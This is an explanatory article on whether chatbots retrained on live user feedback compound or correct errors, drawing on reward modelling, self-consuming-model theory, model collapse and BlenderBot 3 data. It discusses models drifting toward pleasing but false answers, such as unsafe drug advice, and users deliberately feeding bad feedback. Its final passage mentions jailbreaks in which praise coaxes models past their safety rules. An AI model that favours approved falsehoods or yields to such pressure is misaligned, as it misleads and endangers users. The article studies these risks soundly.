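# Learning from live conversations: do errors compound or get corrected over repeated rounds of user feedback?

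## What does it mean for a deployed model to learn from its conversations?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it will write. Once a developer releases the model, the weights normally stay the same, however many people talk to it. But the developer can collect those conversations and users' reactions, train a new version on them and release it to the same public. This cycle is a deployment loop, and each pass from one released version to the next is a round.

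Unlike books, conversation logs depend on the model that learns from them. About half the text in a log is the model's own, and the rest is people responding to it, so a fault in one version affects the data used to train the next. The fault compounds if it becomes more frequent or more severe with each round because earlier rounds shaped the later data. It self-corrects if the loop's own feedback makes it rarer, without a developer stepping in to repair it.

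Most large providers have the conversations they would need for such a loop. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses, and *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. Business use is often exempt. OpenAI, for example, excludes its business customers unless they opt in. These policies establish that a company may train on chats, but not how much those chats contributed to any given release.

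### One round, step by step

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot kindly replies that a normal dose for a few days should be fine, which is the answer the person was hoping for. But the answer is wrong, because taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

The deployed model gives similar replies to people who ask similar questions, but their reactions differ. One user presses the thumbs-up button, another types "thanks" and closes the window, and a third returns two days later to report that the advice alarmed their pharmacist.

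Whether the developer keeps any of this for training depends partly on the user's settings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out, but giving a response a thumbs up or thumbs down can submit the entire conversation for training even after an opt-out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy for Claude, with rated conversations stored for up to five years. So for ChatGPT users who have opted out, only the new conversations they rate can still be used for training, and those are not a random sample.

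Developers then filter the conversations. They strip out personal details, and they may also try to remove abuse and bad-faith feedback. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022 to study this kind of learning. The team planned to score each user's trustworthiness across all of their contributions, then discount those of repeat offenders. Such a filter would not remove the ibuprofen exchange, because everyone in it was polite and sincere.

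Labelling converts the remaining data into something a training program can use. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) describes human reviewers who read a subset of chats, judge whether the responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A reviewer who knows about warfarin could catch the mistake here. Other developers automate this step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns billions of tokens (fragments of words or code), too many for people to read, into reward signals for each update of its coding agent.

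Retraining then adjusts the weights, and the developer tests the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that ChatGPT updates went through at the time:

- automated tests of ability in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat;
- hands-on trials by experienced staff;
- safety evaluations;
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage.

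The A/B test in a deployment loop measures users' approval, so if approval was a misleading signal in training, it can bias the test in the same direction. If the candidate passes, the developer releases it, and it answers the next person with a sore back.

### The kinds of feedback

Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement by the user. The BlenderBot 3 website had thumbs up and thumbs down buttons beside each message. A thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons (off topic, incorrect, rude, spam, other), after which the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. These were organic users, who came for their own purposes and not as paid raters. They liked 4 percent of 9,197 messages from the largest version, disliked about 3 percent, and left most unrated. Design may explain some of the missing feedback in today's products. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative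 AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study carried out with eBay, found current feedback tools hard to discover and unclear in their wording.

Written corrections give a model more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, because they can contain the right answer. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) built a chatbot that asked for such corrections. The bot estimated from each reply how satisfied its partner was. If the estimate was above a threshold, the partner's reply became a new example for the bot to imitate. If it was below, the bot said "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and stored the answer as a different kind of training example. The partners were paid crowdworkers, who may be more patient with such questions than the public. Hancock and colleagues never used the bot's own lines as examples to imitate, because they said that training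 a model on its own output can reinforce its existing failures.

Implicit feedback is what a developer infers from users' behaviour, such as rephrasing a question or leaving. It is far more plentiful than explicit feedback, since every conversation contains some. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for training directly on users' follow-up messages. The method takes a response the model has already written, shows the model the user's next message, and works out how the model would have responded had it seen that message first. Training then shifts the model's original behaviour towards that revised behaviour. The experiments used WildChat, a fixed collection of real conversations, so they did not test what happens over repeated releases.

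Code offers unusually concrete signals. Cursor tracks whether an edit made by its agent, Composer, stays in the user's files and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Medical advice doesn't produce signals this clear. A user who closes the window after an answer about ibuprofen may be satisfied, or may have decided to ask a pharmacist instead.

### How reactions change a model

In OpenAI's account of ChatGPT updates, developers first train a model to imitate good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which they give the model prompts, rate its responses, and update it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

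People cannot rate every response by hand, so developers usually train a second model to do it. This reward model learns to predict human judgements. In the standard recipe, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick one, and the reward model learns to assign each response a number r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two responses have equal scores, people should be equally likely to prefer either one, and if response A scores one point higher, they should prefer it about 73 percent of the time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the main model is then trained to produce responses that score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The judgements behind the scores traditionally come from paid raters, but a deployed model can also learn from its users' judgements. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added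 a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

Some systems skip the reward model and score behaviour directly. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example from Cursor's code-suggestion tool. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

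0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the tool does best by making suggestions only when p exceeds 25 percent. Correctness enters this formula only through acceptance. A subtly broken suggestion that 40 percent of programmers would accept earns 0.15 on average, while a correct one that only 20 percent would accept earns −0.05. A reward model has the same limitation in a less visible form, because it predicts what people will prefer, and people prefer some things that are false.

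### Weights, memories and the current conversation

A chatbot can appear to learn without any change to its weights. When a user points out a mistake, the chatbot often does better for the rest of the conversation because the correction is now part of the text it is working from. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement disappears once the feedback is no longer in that text.

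A per-user memory lasts longer. The product saves notes about a person ("takes warfarin") and supplies them to the model in that person's later chats. OpenAI gives ChatGPT users separate controls for memory and for model improvement, and uses temporary chats for neither.

One user can influence a model's responses to everyone only through its weights, which all users of a released version share. What a user says in a conversation stops affecting the model when the conversation ends, and a personal memory affects only its owner's chats. But when training on one person's thumbs-up changes the weights, it also affects other users, who can't know about it. A single rating may have a tiny effect, but thousands of similar ratings can add up.

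The separation depends on the memory being personal. In *Learning to Repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) kept a model's weights frozen and stored people's corrections in a memory organised by type of mistake, not by user. After someone had pointed out that you must get into a car before driving it, the system could retrieve that advice for similar errors. The corrections came from crowdworkers, but in a public product, a shared memory like this would pass one user's corrections or falsehoods to other users without retraining.

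Putting a lesson into shared weights also raises the question of when and to whom it should apply. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* observes that a single follow-up message may imply several changes that apply under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. For example, "Don't recommend ibuprofen" is a sound note to keep in memory for a user on warfarin, but applying it to everyone with a sore back would be a new error.

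### Large batches and frequent updates

Shuster and colleagues used "continual learning" to describe a model that is retrained periodically, although the phrase can suggest one that changes a little after every exchange. They explained in a footnote to their title that training would take place "in successive large batches" and that the model was not updated online. Large chatbots have mostly been updated periodically too. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year.

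Cursor runs much faster loops. It took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of its suggestion tool and collect the data for the next step. In March 2026 it reported that it could ship a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, which allows up to 33 rounds in a week. Cursor calls its approach "online" or "real-time", though each update still pools many interactions.

Cursor's engineers have a technical reason to hurry. The formula they use to adjust the weights holds only for on-policy data, meaning data produced by the version of the model they are updating. After an update, interactions with the previous version are no longer on-policy. Jackson and colleagues add that training Composer on older data would raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

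A developer with a five-hour training loop can ship a repair the same day, but a fault can also pass through many rounds before anyone investigates it. Short rounds can also use only the feedback that arrives in time. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but if a user takes a bad drug combination on a model's advice, bleeding may not appear for days, after the user's thumbs-up has already been used in training.

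### The hope and the worry

Shuster and colleagues wanted to help researchers study "ever-improving responsible agents that learn through interaction". They argued that paid workers are expensive and may not care about the same topics as organic users, whereas a public deployment could supply both those topics and the corrections. More recent researchers share that hope. The experiments in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) used a fixed set of real conversations, but the researchers predicted "major gains" from a continually updating loop. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a "virtuous cycle" in which a better model produces better interaction records, which yield more useful knowledge for the next round.

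That argument applies equally to a model that has become slightly worse. It produces slightly worse records, and the next version learns from them too unless something in the feedback marks them as worse.

The BlenderBot 3 report also warns that people giving feedback might try to teach the model "erroneous reasoning, misinformation, toxic or other undesirable behavior". Its developers knew that some users would be hostile, as Microsoft had found with its chatbot Tay, and they expected their filters to miss some of these attempts. They wrote that a model trained on the new conversations must not be released to the public until someone had studied how the training affected its safety.

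Training can reinforce the wrong answer about ibuprofen even when no user is hostile. If most people who receive the answer are relieved and press thumbs-up, training makes reassurance more likely, more people receive it, and the next batch of data contains even more approval. If enough of them return with the pharmacist's warning, and the labelling step marks it as a correction, the next version is more likely to tell people to avoid ibuprofen and ask about alternatives. One week's logs could easily contain both reactions.

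## What decides whether an error grows or shrinks from one round to the next?

Simple arithmetic shows which of the two reactions to the ibuprofen answer prevails. The model below uses invented numbers and doesn't describe a real product, but it makes the formal results on retraining easier to follow.

### A small model

Suppose a chatbot gets a share e of its answers wrong. Users approve a wrong answer with probability w and a right one with probability r. The developer keeps the approved answers, discards the rest, and trains the next version to reproduce what remains. The next version's error rate is then

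e′ = ew / (ew + (1 − e)r).

Each round multiplies the odds of error, meaning the number of wrong answers for each right one, by w/r, where w and r are the rates at which users approve wrong and right answers. The error shrinks over repeated rounds if users approve wrong answers less often than right ones, and compounds if they approve them more often.

Suppose a chatbot starts with 10 percent of its answers wrong, and users approve 80 percent of right answers. If they approve 60 percent of wrong ones, the error rate falls to about 2.6 percent after five rounds. These users are poor judges, since they approve most wrong answers, but errors shrink as long as users approve right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. If they approve 90 percent of wrong answers, perhaps because the wrong answers are more reassuring, the error rate rises to about 27 percent after ten rounds and passes 50 percent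 in round 19.

Nineteen rounds would take nearly four years at the pace of GPT-4o's major updates and four days at Cursor's fastest pace. However, a small update probably changes a model less than a large one.

Average approval rises from 78 to 79.5 percent as the first chatbot improves, and from 81 to 82.7 percent as the second gets worse. A developer who watched only approval would think both were improving.

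Now suppose a share m of each round's training data is trusted, meaning it consists of right answers to the same questions from a source independent of the chatbot and its users. While errors are rare, each round multiplies them by about (1 − m)·w/r, so they die out if that factor is below 1. With w = 0.9 and r = 0.8, m must exceed about 11 percent for errors to die out.

| Error rate, starting from 10% (r = 0.8) | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
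|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.6, no trusted data | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| w = 0.9, no trusted data | 11.1% | 16.7% | 26.5% | 54.0% |
| w = 0.9, 5% trusted data | 10.6% | 13.0% | 16.6% | 25.1% |
| w = 0.9, 20% trusted data | 8.9% | 5.6% | 3.2% | 1.1% |

With 5 percent trusted data, the error rate climbs slowly and settles at 55 percent. With 10 percent trusted data it stays at 10 percent, and with 12 percent it eventually falls to zero. The threshold rises with the users' bias. If they approved only 60 percent of right answers, m would have to exceed a third for the error to disappear.

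Repeated rounds also amplify mistakes in the trusted data. If 1 percent of that data were wrong and it made up 20 percent of each round, the chatbot would settle at an error rate of about 2 percent.

### Retraining on the outputs that users pick

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. They had image generators in mind. Midjourney, for example, shows four pictures for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset collects the enlarged ones. In their model, a generator produces K outputs and a user picks output x with probability proportional to e^s(x), where the score s(x) represents how much users like it. The next generator trains on the picks. When K is large, the probability p(x) of each output changes in one round to

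p′(x) = p(x) · e^s(x) / (average of e^s over the generator's outputs).

The small model above is the special case where e^s has only two values, w for wrong answers and r for right ones. The effect is weaker when users have fewer options. If they choose between two answers, a rare error with w/r = 1.125 grows by about 6 percent per round instead of 12.5 percent.

Ferbach and colleagues showed that the average of e^s rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average approaches the highest value available, and the variance approaches zero. So users like the outputs more each round, and the outputs become less varied until only the best-liked ones remain. The first version must already have been able to produce those outputs. If it never warned anyone about warfarin, picking among its outputs would not make a later version do so.

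They also found that, with large K, t rounds of picking and retraining have exactly the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback in which the penalty for drifting from the original model has strength 1/t. Ten modest rounds therefore amount to one run with a tenth of the penalty.

Their experiments ran for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a classifier in place of users. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the generator ended up producing only aeroplanes. In another test, the simulated users preferred the pictures the classifier was most confident about. That rule didn't explicitly favour any class, but some classes are easier to recognise, and the mix of classes became steadily more uneven. When the team made two thirds of the training data real photographs, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average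 score rose and then levelled off.

That outcome matches their theorems on mixed data. Trusted data limit how far the generator can drift as long as users' picks make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of options users choose from (so less than half for pairs and less than a quarter for sets of four). Even then, the generator still moves away from the trusted data towards what users like.

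*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) works out when a feedback loop whose users have different preferences must stay close to a reference model to remain stable. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) studied a mix of genuine users and others who choose by a different standard. The genuine users' satisfaction is still guaranteed to rise if the two groups' preferences correlate positively. If the correlation is negative, that guarantee no longer holds, and adding real data may not restore it.

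Accuracy follows the same logic. In the small model, one round changes the error rate by

e(1 − e)(w − r) / (average approval),

so accuracy improves only if approval and correctness go together. Users who sincerely prefer a comforting falsehood have the same effect on it as users who pick falsehoods on purpose.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets users' tastes drift towards whatever the model produces, rather than keeping them fixed. Without trusted data, any output with a large enough early advantage takes over, and users come to prefer it. In a 20-round simulation on CIFAR-10, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent when the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, and cats took over when they initially preferred cats. With 90 percent real photographs in each round, both runs stayed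 close to an even mix.

Wei and colleagues also proved that enough trusted data leads to a single outcome from any starting point. But at the preference strength used in their main experiments, the proof requires users' picks to make up less than about one ten-billionth of the data. The simulations still stayed balanced when picks made up 10 percent. In another run, a carefully chosen mix of real photographs kept four rare classes above their 8 percent targets at round 20, even though picks made up 67 percent of the data. The theorem shows that trusted data can stabilise a loop, but it gives no useful estimate of how much a real system needs.

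The scoring can also drift if the developer retrains the reward model on the chatbot's latest outputs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses how the main model moves towards poor outputs that the reward model overrates, and how feedback on those outputs then reinforces the reward model's mistakes. In the small model, w rises each round. The paper's remedy adds a term to the main model's training that accounts for the main model's influence on the next reward model. This prevented the collapse in controlled simulations and with Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta.

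Products can also affect each other's feedback loops. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) simulated two image generators that trained partly on each other's pictures. Raising the share of user-picked pictures in one generator's data from 50 to 60 percent improved that generator's score and lowered the other's.

### Where repeated retraining settles

Without trusted data, the small model has two resting points, since a chatbot that is always right or always wrong stays that way. The chatbot that is always wrong doesn't improve because every answer its users approve is wrong.

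*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies such resting points for any model that influences the data it later trains on. Its opening example is a bank that predicts a customer will default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a model performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from using it gives back the same model.

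They proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Let ε measure how far the data shift when the model's weights change by a given amount. The loss, which is the measure of error that training minimises, must curve upwards everywhere like a bowl, with curvature of at least γ. Its slope must also change gradually, at a rate of at most β. Retraining converges if

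ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds remove 99.9 percent of the distance. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, so retraining switches between 0 and 1 for ever.

Retraining can reach a stable point that is not a good one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin has a 70 percent chance of landing heads when the forecast is 50 percent, and that chance rises one point for every five points the forecast rises above 50. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 percent, which matches the coin's true chance at that forecast. A forecast of 83 percent would have a lower average squared error, because a higher forecast makes the coin more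 predictable. Retraining does not reach it because each round treats the latest data as fixed. The two forecasts are close together when the model's influence is weak, and the gap widens as its influence grows.

Later work relaxes the requirement that the model have only a weak influence on the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of step-by-step learning methods reaches stability no matter how the model changes the data. These are methods whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

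Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more hopeful account of where strong feedback leads. His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the ones with high predictions, which makes people watch them for longer. Suppose that watch time is a times the video's quality plus b times the current prediction. If training also penalises large predictions with strength d, the next prediction is

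(a × quality + b × current prediction) / (1 + d).

As long as b is between 0 and 1 + d, the influence of the first prediction fades and the predictions become proportional to quality. If 10 percent of the outcome comes from quality and 90 percent from the platform's own prediction, the predictions still converge to quality, and the gap halves about every seven rounds. If the feedback is too strong for retraining to converge, a large enough penalty restores convergence. The predictions are then the wrong size but still rank the videos correctly.

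The reward model is the part of a chatbot's loop that resembles Hardt's predictor. His result suggests that retraining a reward model can recover what users would approve without the influence of earlier versions, even if those versions have affected their ratings. But w and r already describe what users would approve, so recovering it would not correct an error that users like.

### Errors that grow without anyone's approval

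*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies loops in which users express no preference. A model labels some of the new examples, people label the others, and the next model trains on everything so far. Suppose photographs of female health workers don't show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely label will label every woman a nurse, which raises the share of "nurse" labels in the next training set. A model that samples its labels in the proportions it has learned will keep the share at two thirds.

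They call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias in a model's outputs stays within some small amount δ of the bias in its training data. If people label a share m of each round's new examples, the total growth in bias can never exceed

δ/m,

however many rounds follow. That is 2δ if people label half of the new examples, and 5δ if they label a fifth.

Their three experiments used existing datasets and had no live users. The results differed widely:

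- In a 90-round test on pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80 percent of new examples. Its overall accuracy improved, because the dataset kept growing.
- In a 16-round test on photographs of people doing everyday activities, the share labelled female rose to 97 percent in activities where the true share was about 70 percent. But the first model had already labelled 90 percent as female, so ordinary training caused most of the distortion and feedback added seven points.
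- In a 13-round test, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completed sentences. When the program searched for the likeliest continuation, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it sampled from the likely continuations instead, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

The rise from 2.5 to 5.7 exceeded the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to the text generation method's lack of a calibration guarantee. The same thing could happen in a chat product. If 60 percent of a model's training examples for a question give one answer, and the product always shows the most likely answer, every logged response to that question will give that answer.

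Chance can also remove knowledge. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which successive models trained on earlier models' output lose information about the original data. The main cause is that every round trains on a finite sample. If one answer in 100,000 mentions a rare drug interaction and the developer keeps 50,000 answers, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them mentions it. A model trained only on those answers then cannot relearn it. Limits on what a model can represent and imperfections in training add to the loss. Rare cases disappear first, and later the outputs may bear little resemblance to the original data.

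Shumailov and colleagues tested this without users, over nine rounds with a small language model, OPT-125m. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Perplexity started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when each round trained only on the previous model's output. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original data in every round, performance declined only slightly.

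Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers rarely throw old data away. They compared two ways of training a sequence of models: replacing the data in each round, and adding the new output to everything collected before. For a simple statistical model (linear regression), the expected error after n rounds is proportional to

n, if new data replace old data;

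1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², if data accumulate.

After ten rounds, the error is ten times its starting value if new data replace the old each round, but 1.55 times if the data accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its starting value, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. In small language models trained on children's stories, error also grew when the data were replaced each round, but stayed level or fell when they accumulated. With pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

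Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can halt a model's progress, but also an argument that many catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic set-ups. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, and one remedy it reviews is keeping a high proportion of real data.

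Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering to future work. Their argument concerns random errors, which partly cancel out, whereas a preference for wrong answers adds error in the same direction every round. In the small model, accumulating data greatly slows this compounding but doesn't reverse it. Suppose w = 0.9 and r = 0.8, and the developer adds an equally large batch of approved answers to a growing pool in each round. The error rate then reaches 12.4 percent after ten rounds instead of 26.5 percent, and would take more than 20,000 rounds to reach 27 percent.

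But accumulation also slows self-correction. With w = 0.6, five rounds bring the error rate down to 7.0 percent instead of 2.6 percent, because the old mistakes are still in the pool. Hardt found a similar slowdown when fresh real data are added and users don't pick among outputs. The remaining error halves about every three rounds if each training set is 20 percent fresh data and 80 percent output from the latest model. If the same mixture is instead added to a pool that keeps everything, each halving takes about 32 times as many rounds as have already passed.

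Developers who want fast updates may not be able to use a large pool of old interactions to slow the growth of errors. Cursor, for example, cannot do this because it needs on-policy data.

### How live chat differs from the theory

Large neural networks do not have the bowl-shaped loss that Perdomo and colleagues assume, so nobody can calculate γ/β for ChatGPT and check whether its loop will converge. The proofs about users' picks also assume that each output's probability can change independently of the others. In a language model, the same weights produce every answer, so training that rewards reassurance about ibuprofen may also make the model more reassuring about chest pain, including for users who have never rated an answer. Corrections can spread the same way.

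Taori and Hashimoto assume that the questions stay the same from round to round. People who get a bad medical answer may stop asking medical questions, so the logs would no longer include the users best placed to report the error. A chatbot that becomes more reassuring may also attract more people who want reassurance, which would raise w.

In chat, users can write an answer that the model has never produced, which is an advantage over the picking that the theory describes. Someone who types "my pharmacist says never to combine these" adds information that picking among the model's own outputs could not. But few users give explicit feedback, so w and r may describe a small and unusual group.

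The small model also treats all errors alike, which could badly mislead a developer. Suppose that 9 percent of answers contain obvious errors, which users approve 60 percent of the time, and 1 percent contain pleasing errors, which they approve 90 percent of the time. They approve right answers 80 percent of the time, as before, and there are no trusted data. The total error rate falls from 10 percent to 3.7 percent by round 8 as the obvious errors disappear, then rises to more than 10 percent by round 20, when almost all the errors are pleasing ones. An experiment that stopped after two rounds would have shown an improvement from 10 to 6.6 percent.

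## How well do users' reactions identify a model's errors?

In the small model, errors shrink if users approve wrong answers less often than right ones. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) comes close to measuring those two rates among real users. It analysed 227,637 conversations from BlenderBot 3's public website between August and November 2022.

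Some of these users were not sincere. The team classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages. By this measure, 26 percent of conversations were adversarial, and the team estimated that around 30 percent of participants behaved this way. Users left a thumbs up or thumbs down on fewer than 5 percent of the bot's 2.8 million messages, with about as many up as down.

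### Comparing thumbs with paid raters

The team then showed samples of these messages to paid crowdworkers. Three people judged each message good or bad, and the majority decided.

| Users' reaction | Bot messages | Share that raters called good |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
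| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |

A thumbs-up is some evidence that a message was good, and a thumbs-down is stronger evidence that it was bad, but raters still approved of about half the messages that users disliked. If the raters' verdicts hold for the whole log, users disliked about 6 percent of bad messages and only 1 percent of good ones. But there were more than four good messages for each bad one, so users disliked nearly as many good messages as bad ones.

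By the same arithmetic, w/r is roughly one half, because users liked about 2 percent of good messages and 1 percent of bad ones. In the small model, a developer who trained only on liked messages would roughly halve the odds of error in every round.

That is encouraging, but it depends on what the raters counted as bad. The faults Xu and colleagues report are messages that are inappropriate, off-topic, nonsensical or repetitive, or that ignore what the user just said. A reader can spot all of these from the conversation alone. A false answer about ibuprofen that is fluent and friendly has none of these faults, so both the user and the rater might well call it good.

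Users' likes were only somewhat less reliable in adversarial conversations. Raters approved of 81 percent of the messages that users liked in these conversations, compared with 92 percent in the others. Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations was still genuine.

### What a reward model learns from thumbs

A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can reduce the effect of odd ratings and score messages that nobody rated. Xu and colleagues trained several such models, simple classifiers that label a message good or bad, and tested them on messages where all three paid raters had agreed.

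| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 94,428 thumbs from users | 80.7% |
| The same, without the noisiest users | 82.0% |
| 22,928 labels from paid raters | 88.8% |
| Paid labels plus the cleaned-up thumbs | 89.2% |

To find noisy users, the team trained a model on some of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used it to predict the rest. They dropped anyone who disagreed with its predictions too often. This filter removes people who press buttons at random, but it would also remove a pharmacist who kept marking down an answer that everyone else liked.

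The model trained on paid ratings made 42 percent fewer mistakes than the one trained on raw thumbs ratings, despite having about a quarter as many labels. Part of that advantage comes from the test, because paid raters also supplied its answers. Users and raters may want different things from a chatbot, and a test based on users' opinions could have favoured the thumbs ratings. Even so, adding the cleaned-up thumbs ratings to the paid labels raised accuracy by less than half a point, so they provided little extra information about the raters' standard.

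### Noise and silence

An accuracy of 80.7 percent doesn't reveal whether a deployment loop would correct itself, because that depends on why the remaining judgements are wrong.

Some reactions are wrong by accident. Suppose users mean to approve 80 percent of right answers and 60 percent of wrong ones, as in the earlier example, but press the wrong button a fifth of the time. The recorded approval rates become 68 and 56 percent. The error rate still falls, but more slowly. After five rounds it has dropped from 10 to 4 percent, compared with 2.6 percent without the slips. Slips also slow the growth of errors that users like. They could reverse either trend only if users pressed the wrong button more often than the right one.

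Random noise in users' ratings averages out as ratings accumulate. If each of 101 independent ratings has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. A reward model trained on many ratings of similar answers averages out noise in much the same way.

When an error gets no reaction, collecting more ratings of other answers doesn't help. Applied to the whole BlenderBot 3 log, the raters' verdicts imply that about 93 percent of the bad messages got no reaction. What happens to those errors depends on how the developer treats unrated messages. A model trained only on liked messages learns quickly, but it uses just 2 percent of the log and learns nothing about topics that people don't rate. Training on everything except disliked messages uses nearly the whole log, but at the rates above, the odds of error would take about 15 rounds to halve. For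 an error that nobody ever reacts to, w equals r, and the error stays as common as it was.

### Complaints in the conversation itself

Users also react in what they type next. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real chats with 25 language models. They found feedback in 77 of them, 101 instances in all:

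- 37 repeated or rephrased the request;
- 31 pointed out a mistake, and 18 of these also explained how to fix it;
- 24 asked for something that was missing;
- 9 expressed approval.

Complaints outnumber praise by about ten to one in this typed feedback, whereas thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were about equally common on BlenderBot 3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think this is because users may get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it. The high share of complaints makes typed feedback a promising source of corrections, at least for mistakes that users notice and care about.

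But users often don't comment on a model's errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite an earlier annotation of 100 conversations with Hancock and colleagues' 2019 chatbot. Those conversations contained 48 errors but only 11 instances of feedback. Users who leave after the first answer type no feedback, and about two thirds of the million LMSYS conversations were too short for the method to use.

Estimates of how often people give this kind of feedback vary widely. *WildReward* (2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat and classified 82 percent of users' follow-up messages as neutral and 17 percent as negative. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated only 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the first follow-ups. Definitions explain some of the difference, since Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative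 feedback, while *WildReward* treats related follow-up questions as neutral. But those questions made up only about a tenth of *WildReward*'s sample, so a large gap remains.

No company can read millions of chats by hand, so a program has to find the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used the language model Mixtral, which flagged 134 passages as feedback, but only 58 of these matched the 101 that the human annotator had marked. Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt for GPT-4o-mini, but when it labeled whole conversations, it found only 36 percent of the feedback, and 39 percent of what it flagged was not feedback. Today's models would probably do better, but it would still be uncertain whether a user who rephrases a question is correcting the chatbot or their own unclear wording. In LMSYS, the requests that led to complaints were slightly less clear and specific than average.

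Even when it is detected perfectly, users' approval is a misleading signal for requests that a model should refuse. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to typed praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when they read some of these conversations, they saw users praising a model for going along with requests it should have refused. Many of the LMSYS cases were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, in which the user offered praise as encouragement. *WildReward* reports the opposite problem, in which users mark a model down for a correct refusal.

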